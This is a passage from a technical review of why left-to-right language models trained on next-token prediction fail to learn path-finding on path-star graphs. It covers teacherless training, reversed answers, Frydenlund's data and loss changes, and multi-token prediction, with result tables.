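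- Mamba, a recurrent network, also trained from scratch, that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

Training continued until the models fitted the training answers perfectly, which usually took about ten epochs for GPT-2 Large. The models trained from scratch ran for up to 500 epochs.

The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 Large solved under ordinary next-token training and under three modified versions of the task. In the "first node only" column, the model had to produce just that node. The path length includes the centre.

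| Paths | Path length | Chance | Next-token training | First node only | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

After next-token training, GPT-2 Large, GPT-Mini and Mamba all found the right path about as often as random guessing would. On new graphs with five short paths, for example, GPT-Mini solved 19.1 per cent and Mamba 20.2 per cent. The graphs with twenty paths are an exception to the pattern of memorisation, because all three models struggled to fit even the training examples.

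Accuracy was at chance for paths of length 5 and length 20. Because it could not fall further as paths got longer, these results neither contradict nor confirm the argument that difficulty grows exponentially with path length.

A cruder method should have worked on the smallest graphs, which was to store the first node's place in the list for each order of the edges. Two paths of length 5 have eight edges, which can appear in 40,320 orders, so 200,000 examples cover almost all of them. The method would therefore have solved nearly every new graph, but none of the three models learned it. It is not feasible with five paths, which have 20 edges and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders.

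To check that the models were using the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan inserted a random neighbour of the centre as the first node of the answer and counted how often the model then followed that neighbour's path exactly to its end. GPT-Mini and GPT-2 Large did so on at least 99.7 per cent of held-out graphs, and Mamba on at least 95.9 per cent, excluding the graphs with twenty paths. With ten paths, nine out of ten inserted nodes were wrong, so the models routinely followed a path to its end even though it didn't lead to the goal named in the prompt.

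This result also adds to Frydenlund's observation about learning order. A model that produced the last token by copying the goal from the query would have ended a wrong path with the goal. These trained models did not, so they must have used the edge look-up for the last token too, even if copying had fitted that token earlier in training.

Another test ruled out accumulated errors as the explanation. When given the correct first node, GPT-Mini completed the rest of the path with high accuracy, even on paths of length 40.

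The failure has appeared in more than one research group's code. Frydenlund trained a smaller transformer on 2 million examples, ten times as many, and reshuffled each edge list at every epoch to discourage memorisation. He ran 11 trials for each number of paths from two to five, and all 44 models overfitted without learning the task. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) also reproduced the failure in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, but found that models succeed when one fixed graph is stored in the weights instead of listed in the prompt.

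### Training on the first node alone

GPT-2 Large still performed at chance on all five kinds of graph in the "first node only" runs, which removed the later nodes. Frydenlund got the same result with his smaller transformer. This suggests that the later nodes were not preventing the networks from learning the first one.

This result rules out direct interference as the main cause, at least for these models. It is consistent with the cheat removing help from the later nodes, but it can't show that those nodes would have helped. Frydenlund therefore calls the cheat a "red herring" in explaining why the goal alone doesn't give the network enough information to learn from. He suspects that part of the answer is the shuffled edge list, which makes it hard for a left-to-right model to represent whole paths.

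To find out whether the later nodes could help, we need an experiment in which they remain in the loss but the cheat doesn't work.

### Hiding the correct answer during training

Teacherless training is such an experiment. Monea and colleagues (2023) had proposed the method to speed up text generation, and it is a form of multi-token prediction. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced every answer token in the network's input with the same dummy token but kept the correct answer as the target. The loss becomes

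L = − Σᵢ log p(rᵢ | prompt, dummy, …, dummy)

where the number of dummy tokens tells the network which position it is predicting. To predict the node after 8, the network no longer has the 8 to look up. It has to work out every node from the edge list and the query. When the model generates an answer, it again receives dummy tokens instead of its own output.

GPT-2 Large now solved nearly all new graphs with two, five or ten short paths, and 98.8 per cent of those with two paths of length 10. It had the same number of training examples and the same kind of prompt as before. So the network could represent a solution, and 200,000 examples contained enough information to learn one, which means the earlier failure had another cause.

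The later nodes seem to have helped the network learn the backward solution one look-up at a time. With five paths, accuracy rose first at the node just before the goal, then at the node before that, and last at the first node. We would expect this order because the node before the goal requires a single look-up, and once the network can find it, the preceding node requires only one more. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed the same right-to-left order. A network that solves the task this way must compute the whole path internally before it outputs the first node.

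But teacherless training was unreliable. Across three models and six kinds of graph, it succeeded in 5 of 18 cases. Four of these were with GPT-2 Large, and the other was with GPT-Mini on the simplest graph. Mamba never succeeded. In most of the failures, the models couldn't fit the training data, because without the cheat even the later nodes are hard.

Removing the cheat therefore helps some models but isn't enough for others. GPT-2 Large is bigger than GPT-Mini and was already trained on text, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Still, the successful cases are the best evidence for lost help in these experiments, because the later nodes were in the loss with and without the cheat, and only their inputs changed.

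### Writing the path backwards

The other intervention kept teacher forcing but reversed the answer, so the model wrote "7 2 8 4" instead of "4 8 2 7". The goal then comes first, and the model can copy it from the query. It can find each later node with a single look-up of the edge that leads into the node it just wrote.

GPT-2 Large solved at least 99.6 per cent of new graphs of every kind. GPT-Mini and Mamba solved at least 96 per cent of every kind except graphs with twenty paths, of which they solved none.

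The reversal shows that these networks can read a shuffled edge list and follow it in the direction that the backward solution needs. Teacher forcing is evidently harmless when the rule that reads the answer prefix is also a step of the full solution. But the reversal is weaker evidence for lost help than the teacherless result is, because reversing the answer removes the hard token, and we would expect that to work whatever had made the first node hard.

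This remedy also requires knowing the easy order in advance. That order is obvious for a path-star graph, but in ordinary writing it usually isn't clear which parts depend on which.

Together, the interventions show that ordinary next-token training failed on a task these networks could represent and, in some cases, learn. They don't show that every form of next-token training would fail, and *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports several changes that let left-to-right models learn the task.

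### How much memory the first node takes

A network that has learned to narrow the first node to d neighbours needs log₂ d more bits to store the right one for a training example. For five paths, this is 2.32 bits, the same quantity as the loss of 1.61 in different units. Storing the first node of all 200,000 examples then takes

200,000 × log₂ 5 ≈ 464,000 bits

or about 58 kilobytes. With two paths it takes 200,000 bits, and with ten about 664,000.

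Whether this is a lot for a neural network depends on how much one can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random strings, which have no general rule to learn. They measured how many bits shorter an ideal encoding of the training strings becomes when it can use the trained model's predictions. As the training set grew, this total rose and then levelled off at a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

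At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model would need about 129,000 parameters to store the 464,000 bits required to memorise the first node. That is about 0.6 per cent of GPT-Mini's parameters outside its embeddings, which number about 21 million based on its published dimensions. For GPT-2 Large, the share is about 0.02 per cent.

The capacity estimate could be too high for this task, because storing random strings is different from storing a single label for each long prompt. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of 0.78 bits per parameter from experiments with random labels. Even at that rate, storing the first nodes would use less than 3 per cent of GPT-Mini's capacity.

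Every model in the study therefore had ample capacity to memorise its training data, so a lack of capacity did not push the networks towards a general rule. Morris and colleagues found that on ordinary text, models began to replace memorised details with general patterns once the data exceeded their capacity. By the two estimates above, it would take somewhere between 7 and 33 million path-star graphs with five paths for the first nodes alone to fill GPT-Mini's capacity. A training set that large would prevent complete memorisation, but the network could still remain at the chance plateau, because running out of capacity doesn't make the backward solution any easier to find.

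### From graphs to stories

Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they say it's unclear whether the failure occurs in ordinary text generation. They expect it in tasks that require planning a later part of the text before writing an earlier part, and give stories as an example.

In their example, Alex and Bob are friends who want to defeat an evil king. Bob turns on Alex and loses the fight. Bob then reveals that he was a double agent, that the king had ordered the attack, and that he lost on purpose. Alex uses Bob's inside information to defeat the king. An author would have to plan the revelation before writing the betrayal, just as a model has to find the end of the path before it can choose the first node.

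Under teacher forcing, the network predicts the revelation with the betrayal already in its input. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it would learn to explain whatever has happened so far, and would then no longer learn from the revelation how to set up a betrayal. Such a model would write stories that introduce conflicts arbitrarily and resolve them in contrived ways. They haven't tested the conjecture and note that doing so would be difficult.

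Stories may not behave like path-star graphs. Every path in a given experiment has the same length, whereas the distance between a twist and its explanation varies from story to story. In his *FAQ* on the paper, Nagarajan expects models to solve the path-star task if the training data mix graphs of varying complexity. A mixture could help because the network could learn the single look-up that short paths require, then extend it to longer paths. Nagarajan adds that the cheat might waste training effort even if a model eventually recovers from it.

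The cheat is also less complete in a story. On a graph, the previous node determines the next one exactly, so the loss at the later nodes falls to zero. In a story, knowing about the betrayal isn't enough to predict the revelation word for word, so some loss remains, and part of it may still train the network to represent where the story is going.

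## Small changes that make the same graph task learnable

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token training for the failure on path-star graphs. Frydenlund questioned this in 2024, because other features of their set-up might also make the first node hard to learn. By 2025 he had found several changes to the data, the inputs or the loss that let small left-to-right transformers learn the task, at least on small graphs.

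### Misleading correlations and the order of the prompt

One suspected cause was the fixed training set. With two paths of length 5 and 100 possible labels, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, so a set of 2 million examples almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. A network can then fit the first node without using the goal, because anything that identifies the graph, such as a chance combination of labels, also identifies the answer.

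To break these correlations, Frydenlund put a second copy of each graph, with a different goal, in the same batch. On graphs with three, four or five paths, this stopped the memorisation but didn't lead to learning. All 33 left-to-right models stayed at the chance plateau, and no gap opened between training and validation loss.

The order of the prompt was another suspected cause of the failure. A left-to-right transformer represents each edge using only the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan put the query after the graph, so the network processes the edges before the goal. Shuffling the edges adds a second difficulty, because the network needs one rule for joining "8 2" and "2 7" when "8 2" comes first and another when "2 7" does.

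Frydenlund tested this by keeping the edges of each path together and in order, and shuffling only the paths. With the query last, all 11 runs learned the task with two paths, but only one of 11 learned it with five. With the query first, all 44 runs succeeded. But this version has a trivial solution. The edge with the first node is always the same distance before the edge with the goal, so the network can count back from the goal. When he shuffled the edges individually again, putting the query first didn't help in any of 44 runs.

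He had some success with an encoder-decoder transformer, which reads the prompt in both directions and is trained with teacher forcing to write the answer from left to right. With individually shuffled edges and two extra copies of each graph, it learned the three-path task in 5 of 11 runs. Teacher forcing therefore doesn't always prevent a network from learning to predict the first node, but these runs don't show whether a purely left-to-right model could do it.

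### The standard task with fresh data

For his 2025 experiments, Frydenlund used left-to-right transformers with eight layers and 64-dimensional embeddings, far smaller than GPT-Mini. A program generated new graphs throughout training, totalling 100 million examples per run. He put the query first and used only as many labels as the graph had nodes. Each experiment had five runs with different random seeds, and a run counted as a success if the model got more than 95 per cent of answers entirely right.

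All 40 runs on the standard task still failed. The graphs had two to five paths of length 5 or 7. In 39 of the runs, the model predicted the first node at chance and the next two nodes perfectly.

Memorisation can't explain this result. Even the smallest of these graphs, with nine nodes, has about 15 billion possible prompts, so fewer than 1% of training examples repeat an earlier one. Accuracy on the first node had plateaued at chance. In the original experiments, the training examples did repeat, and the model memorised the first node without learning a general rule for it. Bachmann and Nagarajan were therefore right that a shortage of data was not the root cause.

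### Putting the edges in order

Frydenlund then changed the edge list so that each path's edges appeared in order from the centre outwards, with other paths' edges scattered among them. Counting back from the goal no longer works, because the gaps between a path's edges vary. The network still has to trace the path, but it needs only one rule for joining edges, since the edge nearer the centre always comes first in the list.

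Now 18 of 20 runs learned the task with paths of length 5. The left-to-right constraint accounts for part of the difficulty. Accuracy at the later nodes didn't change when the models learned the first node, which Frydenlund takes as a sign that they still used the Clever Hans cheat at the later nodes.

Frydenlund also tuned his settings on the ordered edges, because it's impossible to tune a learning rate on a task where every setting gives chance accuracy. He then used the same settings for all the other experiments, in which the edges were fully shuffled.

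### Hiding part of the answer prefix

Frydenlund's next change hid only part of the answer from the model, whereas teacherless training hides all of it. He replaced randomly chosen answer tokens in the model's input with a mask token or a random node. The model still predicted one token at a time from left to right, and he still trained it on the next-token loss.

In the earlier example, the answer is "4 8 2 7". If the 8 is hidden, the network can't find the 2 by looking up the edge that starts with 8, but it can by looking up the edge that ends with the goal, 7. That look-up is also the first of the two steps needed to work out the 8 from the goal, so the network is trained on that step separately. Random nodes also make the cheat unreliable, since following an edge from a wrong node leads to a wrong prediction.

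Masking doesn't always lead to this backward search. If the network can see one node but not the next, it can predict the node after the hidden one by following two edges forwards. Frydenlund says it's unclear whether practising this forward search helps with the backward search.

Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that several of them reach near-perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths. It also finds that only filling in the path in reverse order gives a robust learning signal.

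### Losses over all the remaining nodes

Another change leaves the correct answer prefix in place and adds a second loss, which trains an internal layer to predict all the nodes still to come. In the bag-of-words version, the target probability is spread evenly over the remaining nodes. In the ranking version, the network gives every node a score, and the scores must follow the order of the path, with all nodes on the path above all others. The added loss is

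Σ max(0, 1 − (σⱼ − σₖ))

where σ is a score and the sum runs over all pairs in which node j should rank above node k. A pair contributes nothing once j leads by at least 1.

When the model must predict the 8, the correct ranking is 8, 2, 7, then everything else. This single position now trains every stage of the backward search, though the cheat still lowers the ordinary loss at later positions.

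The ranking loss was the most successful of Frydenlund's changes. A third version, which gave nearer nodes larger target probabilities, did worse, and he suspects this was because distant nodes had too little weight in the loss. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also found that a ranking loss gave perfect accuracy on graphs with five paths of length 5, where models with four parallel prediction heads failed. Parallel heads can work on smaller graphs, and *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) traces their success to the same backward search. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports success on all its path-star graphs with a loss on the network's next internal state instead of on future tokens.

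### Writing an intermediate sequence first

Frydenlund also had models write a scratchpad, an intermediate sequence that comes before the answer. A scratchpad containing the path in reverse made the task trivial, as expected. Letting the models list the path's nodes in any order worked on small graphs, but they never learned to list the nodes in reverse, which would have been easier.

In the most informative scratchpad, the model had to list the first and last node of every path, sorted by label. For the example graph, sorting by first node gives "5 6 8 7 9 3". Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models learned to find the centre's neighbours and sort them, but after writing the 5 they could only guess which last node belonged to it. With four paths, they guessed right a quarter of the time for the first pair, a third for the second and half for the third, as fewer options remained.

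Each first node leads to exactly one last node, so the models have no path to choose here. They struggled to trace a path over several edges, and Frydenlund concludes that this, rather than planning, makes the path-star task hard. This seems right for these small models. But choosing the correct first node also requires tracing a path, so we can't tell from this experiment how they would handle a choice once they could trace.

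### Changing the training graphs and the query

The remaining changes leave the ordinary next-token loss and the correct answer prefix alone. They make some of the training problems shorter.

**Trees instead of paths.** Suppose node 8 in the example also led to a dead end, node 11. Frydenlund had the model write the dead end first and then the branch with the goal, so the answer becomes "4 8 11 2 7". After the 8, a look-up gives two candidates, and the model must work out which one leads to 7. It faces the same problem at the first node, but here the goal is closer. The cheat also fails after the 11, because no edge leads from 11 to 2. Models trained mostly on such trees, with 10 per cent ordinary path-star graphs, learned to solve path-star graphs.

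Trees with more branches at each split rarely worked. The order of the branches in these trees was partly arbitrary, so Frydenlund spread the target probability evenly over the valid branches. He suspects this taught the models to guess evenly among neighbours, as they do when they fail on the original task.

**Other nodes as the goal.** During training, the query names a random node on the path instead of always the last one, and the model still writes the whole path. When the named node is close to the centre, the model needs only one or two look-ups to find the first node. At test time, the query names the last node as usual. Training succeeded in 16 of 20 runs with paths of length 5.

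When Frydenlund repeated this with a fixed training set, 100 labels and the query after the graph, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. He thinks these settings may explain why Hu and colleagues (2025) had found no benefit from the same change. He changed all three settings at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh data.

**Mixed graph sizes.** Nagarajan predicted that models would learn the task from graphs of varying complexity, and Frydenlund confirmed this for path length. All 20 runs succeeded when training mixed paths of lengths 2 to 5. Mixing graphs with different numbers of paths, all of length 5, didn't help in any run, so the models evidently needed examples with fewer steps, not just more variety.

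In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) had already found that mixed lengths work when the model outputs only one token. They trained small transformers to predict the next node on the way from a start to a goal in a given graph. They used new graphs throughout training and varied the required lookahead evenly up to 20 steps. The resulting model was nearly perfect on held-out graphs of several kinds, including path-star graphs. It had no later answer tokens to learn from, so any help must have come from the shorter examples. Most of these models had no left-to-right mask, which probably made the task easier.

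### Success rates by graph size

The table shows the percentage of Frydenlund's runs that succeeded. Each cell gives the results for two, three, four and five paths, in that order. A dash means he didn't report the experiment.

| Change | Length 5 | Length 7 | Length 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
| Edges in order | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 60, 0, 0 | 40, 0, –, – |
| Mask tokens over stretches of the answer | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 80, 40, 20, 40 | 40, 0, 0, 0 |
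| Bag-of-words loss | 100, 100, 20, 20 | 60, 100, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 20, 0 |
| Ranking loss | 100, 100, 100, 80 | 100, 100, 80, 60 | 100, 100, 100, 60 |
| Scratchpad with path nodes in any order | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 100, 40, 0, 0 |
| Trees with two-way splits | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 100, 20, 60 | 80, 0, 0, 0 |
| Any path node as the goal | 100, 100, 80, 40 | 100, 80, 20, 40 | – |
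| Mixed lengths, from 2 up to this length | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 60, 20, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |

Each cell has five runs, so 60 and 100 per cent differ by only two runs, and small differences between methods mean little. The contrast with the unchanged task is much clearer.

### Too much supervision

Frydenlund attributes these results to supervision adulteration, his term for extra training information that spoils the task, in this case the correct answer prefix. Given that prefix, the model can look up each later node and has to find a path only at the first, so training no longer includes the shorter searches that the later nodes would otherwise require.

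Frydenlund argues that his successful changes to the shuffled task all restore some form of subtask decomposition, his term for learning a long problem through its shorter parts. Masking and the ranking loss restore it within a single example, while mixed lengths restore it across examples.

This is a version of the lost-help explanation. It shares Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that the cheat uses up the supervision in the later nodes, but differs on whether we have to prevent the cheat. Masking can't settle this, because it disrupts the cheat and also provides shorter problems. Mixed lengths and varied goals are better tests because they leave every node after the first open to the cheat. The models still learn to find the path, so preventing the cheat is not the only way to restore the help.

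Frydenlund also claims that decomposition is necessary, which goes beyond his evidence. When he put the edges in order, all the training graphs were the same size, the query always named the last node, and the cheat still worked at the later nodes, so the model had no shorter problems to learn from. Yet 18 of 20 runs on paths of length 5 learned the first node from its own loss. Decomposition may be necessary when the edges are shuffled, but the loss on one hard token can be enough to learn from when the search is short and the prompt is easier to process. He acknowledges that he doesn't know why decomposition would be necessary, or whether a learned shortcut does active harm.

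### What remains of the original claim

The failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported is real, and Frydenlund's 40 failed runs with fresh data make it more convincing. Their argument about blind search also still holds, because it applies only when the model has no helpful experience, whereas short paths provide that experience.

The results do refute the broader idea that left-to-right models can't learn this kind of search through next-token training. The strongest counterexamples are mixed lengths and varied goals, because they change only the training data. Masking is a weaker counterexample because it removes part of teacher forcing. The ranking loss is also weaker, since Frydenlund himself doesn't count it as strict next-token training.

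Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues still wrote in late 2025 that the failure "comes from optimization under the next-token objective". This is accurate for shuffled graphs of a single size, where changing the objective fixes the problem. But changing the data while keeping the objective also fixes it, so the failure depends on the combination of objective and data.

According to Frydenlund, the conjecture that the problem extends to stories is unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The success of mixed path lengths makes the conjecture less plausible, because dependencies in ordinary text also vary in length. But he didn't test ordinary text, and his models often failed to progress from short paths to slightly longer ones.

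### Why the changes work less well on larger graphs

Some of the models counted as failures in the table had started to learn the first node and might have succeeded with more training. Frydenlund also counted how many runs beat chance by more than 10 percentage points. With the ranking loss and five paths of length 12, all five runs passed this threshold, though none reached 95 per cent accuracy.

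Network depth may be another limit. A network that follows one edge per layer needs more layers for longer paths, and the eight layers in Frydenlund's network are too few for the longest ones. Joining short stretches of path into longer ones takes fewer layers. Saparov and colleagues found this procedure when they examined their trained models, so networks can learn it by gradient descent, but Frydenlund doesn't know whether this is harder than learning to follow one edge at a time. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because success also falls as the number of paths grows, and extra paths don't add steps to the search.

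The changes to the data may also use examples inefficiently. With mixed lengths or varied goals, each example still has only one token that the cheat can't predict, while masking and the ranking loss can train several steps of the search from one example.

Frydenlund suggests that training on graphs whose subproblems match the full problem more closely would help. But Saparov and colleagues had similar trouble even with more varied graphs and up to 883 million examples. They trained 14 models for each maximum graph size, and the share that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Frydenlund reads their results as showing that fewer than 20 per cent of models learned the task for graphs with more than 40 nodes.

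Making the models larger didn't solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models reached the plateau sooner than small ones, but Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much training it needed to leave the plateau. Left-to-right models showed the same pattern. Training the models to write out a depth-first search, which explores one branch at a time and backtracks at dead ends, made the task easier, but they still struggled on larger graphs.

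## Predicting several tokens at once

Frydenlund's changes to the training data gave the network shorter searches to learn from. Multi-token prediction, which trains the network to predict several future tokens from the same point, can do something similar without changing the data. Developers of some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, already use a form of it.

### Parallel heads

The simplest version, which Gloeckle and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts k output heads on one shared transformer. Each head turns the network's internal state into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. Head 1 predicts the next token, head 2 the token after that, and so on. For a sequence x₁, …, x_T, the loss is

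L = − (1/T) Σₜ (1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where m runs from 1 to k and pₘ is the distribution from head m. With k = 1, this is the ordinary next-token loss, averaged over positions. Training still uses teacher forcing, but at position t every head receives the correct tokens only up to t. After training, the model can generate text with head 1 alone, one token at a time.

In the earlier path "4 8 2 7", 4 is the centre and 7 is the goal. When the input ends with the 4, head 2 has to predict the 2. It can't use the Clever Hans cheat, because the 8 isn't in its input. Following two edges outwards from the centre leaves one candidate on each of the three paths, and giving them equal probability results in a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. To reduce the loss further on new graphs, head 2 has to use the goal, and it can find the 2 by looking up the pair that ends in 7. Head 1 needs the same look-up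 and one more to find the 8.

Parallel heads add predictions that the cheat can't fit. Unlike teacherless training, they don't remove the cheat, because head 1 can still use it at the later nodes.

### Two tokens are enough on a small graph

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with parallel heads on path-star graphs, each with two paths of five nodes, counting the centre. A 16-million-parameter model with two heads solved 100 per cent of new graphs after training on 500,000 examples. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent, the chance level, however many examples they used. Each result is an average over three runs.

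One extra token is probably enough because it gives the model a series of targets that get harder one step at a time. At the centre, head 2 still has to work back two steps from the goal, but its targets further along the path are easier. It can copy the goal from the query, and it can find the node before the goal with one backward look-up, whereas going forwards would take two. Its targets therefore need zero, one and two backward look-ups, and the first node needs three. Huang and colleagues don't report the order in which the heads learned, so their results don't show whether learning followed this sequence.

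### Binary trees and the role of the cheat

To test whether multi-token prediction helps only by avoiding the cheat, Huang and colleagues designed a task where the cheat isn't available. In their binary trees, every node on the way to the goal has two outgoing edges, so looking up the previous node leaves two candidates and a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model must use the goal to choose between them at each step.

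Models trained on next-token prediction now began to learn, and their accuracy rose with model size and the amount of data. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or small models. Huang and colleagues conclude that its advantage can't come only from bypassing the cheat.

The tree also changes what the model can learn from the later positions. At the last step, the model can copy the goal. One step earlier, it has to look up the goal's parent, and each step before that takes one more backward look-up. A single tree therefore contains searches of every length up to the full one, and next-token training has a separate loss term for each. Under this interpretation, the later steps act as shorter versions of the first step's search, much as short paths do in a mixture of path lengths. This would explain why next-token training starts to work, and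 why multi-token prediction still does better when data are scarce, since its extra heads train several of these searches from every position.

Huang and colleagues did not test this interpretation. If it is right, models should learn the decisions nearest the goal first, and training on the first decision alone should fail. Frydenlund's results with two-way trees support the interpretation indirectly, because models trained mostly on those trees also learned to solve path-star graphs.

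Memorisation could also explain the results. Huang and colleagues point out that a fixed tree structure allows only a finite number of problems, so a large network trained on around 500,000 examples might memorise all of them and score perfectly on a test set that contains nothing new. We would then also expect accuracy to rise with data and model size. They therefore give more weight to the comparisons with limited data or small models, where multi-token prediction had its clearest advantage.

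### Countdown and 3-SAT

Two further tasks do not involve graphs of paths. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. For example, it can make 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97 by writing (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). A wrong first operation can make the target unreachable, so the model has to find the whole expression before it starts writing.

In 3-SAT, the model must assign true or false to each variable so that every clause holds. A clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "A is true or B is false or C is true". The formulas had 7 variables and 45 clauses. If the clauses are random, a given assignment satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)⁴⁵, or about 0.25 per cent. There are only 128 assignments, so a formula that has a solution usually has very few.

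The table gives the percentage of test problems that Huang and colleagues' models solved.

| Tokens predicted at once | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 82.8 |
| 6 | 63.2 | 82.0 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The Countdown gain is small and uneven, and each figure is the model's best result at any point in training, which tends to overstate the performance of noisy runs. The 3-SAT gain is far too large to dismiss this way, and its figures come from the end of training.

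3-SAT may resemble the path-star task in that the last part of the answer is easier to predict than the first. Once six of the seven values are in the answer prefix, the last one follows from any clause that the other six leave unsatisfied, but the first value must be predicted without any earlier values. If the answer uses one token per value, a model with seven heads has to predict all seven from the same point, and this setting worked best. But we can't tell from test accuracy alone whether the next-token model had memorised its 50,000 training formulas or had never fitted them.

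### How a second head can train the first layer

Huang and colleagues also analyse mathematically how the second head helps. They use a transformer with two layers and one attention head in each, and a path-star graph with two paths of three nodes. This is one of their examples:

```
Position:   1  2    3  4    5  6    7  8     9     10
Token:      3  7    6  0    7  2    3  6     0     3
            edge    edge    edge    edge    goal  start

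Answer after the start:   6  0
```

The hard token is the 6, which the model has to predict from position 10. The following circuit finds it:

1. In layer 1, every position copies the token just before it. Position 10 receives the 0, which is the goal. Position 4, where the 0 appears in the edge list, receives the 6.
2. In layer 2, position 10 uses the 0 it has received to search the prompt for another 0. It finds position 4 and outputs what layer 1 put there, which is the 6.

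The 0 at position 9 would match as well, so layer 2 also needs a negative weight that makes it ignore that position.

Both layers have to work before the circuit gives the right answer, which makes it hard to learn from the 6 alone. The second head has an easier target, the 0, and in this model it reads only the output of layer 1. Its loss L₂ therefore doesn't depend on the weights W⁽²⁾ of layer 2:

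∂L₂ / ∂W⁽²⁾ = 0

The whole gradient of L₂ goes to layer 1 without passing through an untrained layer 2. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling.

At the start of training, position 10 gives each of the ten positions an attention weight of 0.1. The goal is at position 9 in every example, but its place in the edge list varies. In the equations of the proof, the attention score for position 9 rises at a rate of 0.4, while the scores for the eight edge-list positions fall at an average rate of 0.0375. The gap keeps growing until layer 1 attends only to the preceding token. Because the score depends only on the distance between two positions, the other positions, including position 4, also come to attend to the token before them.

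Layer 2's problem is then simpler because it already receives the goal as its search key. The loss on the hard token strengthens matches between identical labels until attention converges on the goal's position in the edge list.

Under next-token training, by contrast, the gradient initially pushes layer 1 to attend to positions where the 6 might be, because the untrained layer 2 averages over all positions. The 6 is never at position 9. Huang and colleagues show that the first update therefore lowers the score for the preceding position and raises the others, moving layer 1 away from the circuit.

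This calculation covers only the direction of the first update, and only the loss on the hard token. It leaves out the loss on the last node, which next-token training also includes. So the theorem doesn't rule out that next-token training could find the circuit later, although the small models that Huang and colleagues trained failed to find it.

### What the proof simplifies

The proof that multi-token prediction succeeds relies on further simplifications. The prompt always puts the goal just before the start node, so a fixed rule about position retrieves it. Layer 1 can use only distance, not token content. Training has two phases. The first uses only the second head's loss. Layer 1 is then frozen, and the second phase uses only the hard token's loss.

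The most important simplification is that the second head takes its input directly from layer 1. In the full-size networks, every head sits on top of the last layer, so its gradient can pass through all the layers below. Skip connections in transformers carry each layer's output to the top unchanged, so they could let a head train an early layer fairly directly, but the heads' effects on different layers would not be exactly separated.

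The circuit also gets the last node wrong. After the model has written the 6, layer 1 still retrieves the goal and layer 2 outputs the 6 again instead of the 0. The loss at that position grows with the circuit's weights, but its gradient shrinks exponentially, so training can't easily correct the error. A complete solution would need another attention head to look up the last node.

With three nodes per path, one look-up is enough, so the difficulty can't be the blind search over many steps that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe. The proof shows how learning even one look-up can fail when two untrained layers depend on each other. This fits the lost-help explanation. The second head adds a loss term for an intermediate step, as the slope labels did in the experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, and no existing term needs to be removed.

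Huang and colleagues checked the result on a standard transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, using a million graphs, each with five paths of five nodes. Next-token training reached 97 per cent accuracy on the training graphs and 20 per cent on new ones, so the model had memorised the first node. With three prediction heads, accuracy was 100 per cent on both. At the hard token, the next-token model attended mainly to the start node in layers 7 and 8, while the three-head model attended mainly to the goal in layers 3 and 4. A backward search would produce the three-head model's pattern, although attention maps don't prove that a network uses what it attends to.

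### Other ways to supply information about the future

Parallel heads don't always succeed with five paths. In *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025) found that parallel heads solved graphs with two paths of five nodes but failed on larger graphs. The two studies used networks of different sizes, and Ahn and colleagues gave each head its own transformer block, so it's unclear why the results differ.

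Ahn and colleagues argue that parallel heads require too little of a network because each head predicts its token separately. Suppose a sequence starts with four random bits, and the next three bits repeat the first three if the fourth is 1 and flip them if it is 0. Before the fourth bit appears, each of the last three is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so remembering the first three does not improve the separate predictions. A network has to remember the first three to predict the remaining four bits jointly.

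The proposed alternative, joint prediction, gives the correct intermediate tokens to one small attention layer. This layer can't attend to the prompt. Besides those tokens, it receives only the network's state at a single position. Given that the next node is 8, it can't follow the edge from 8 unless that state already contains the edge. The version in DeepSeek-V3 lacks this restriction. Its extra layers can attend to the whole context as well as the correct intermediate tokens, so the cheat is still possible, and this version struggled on the same graphs.

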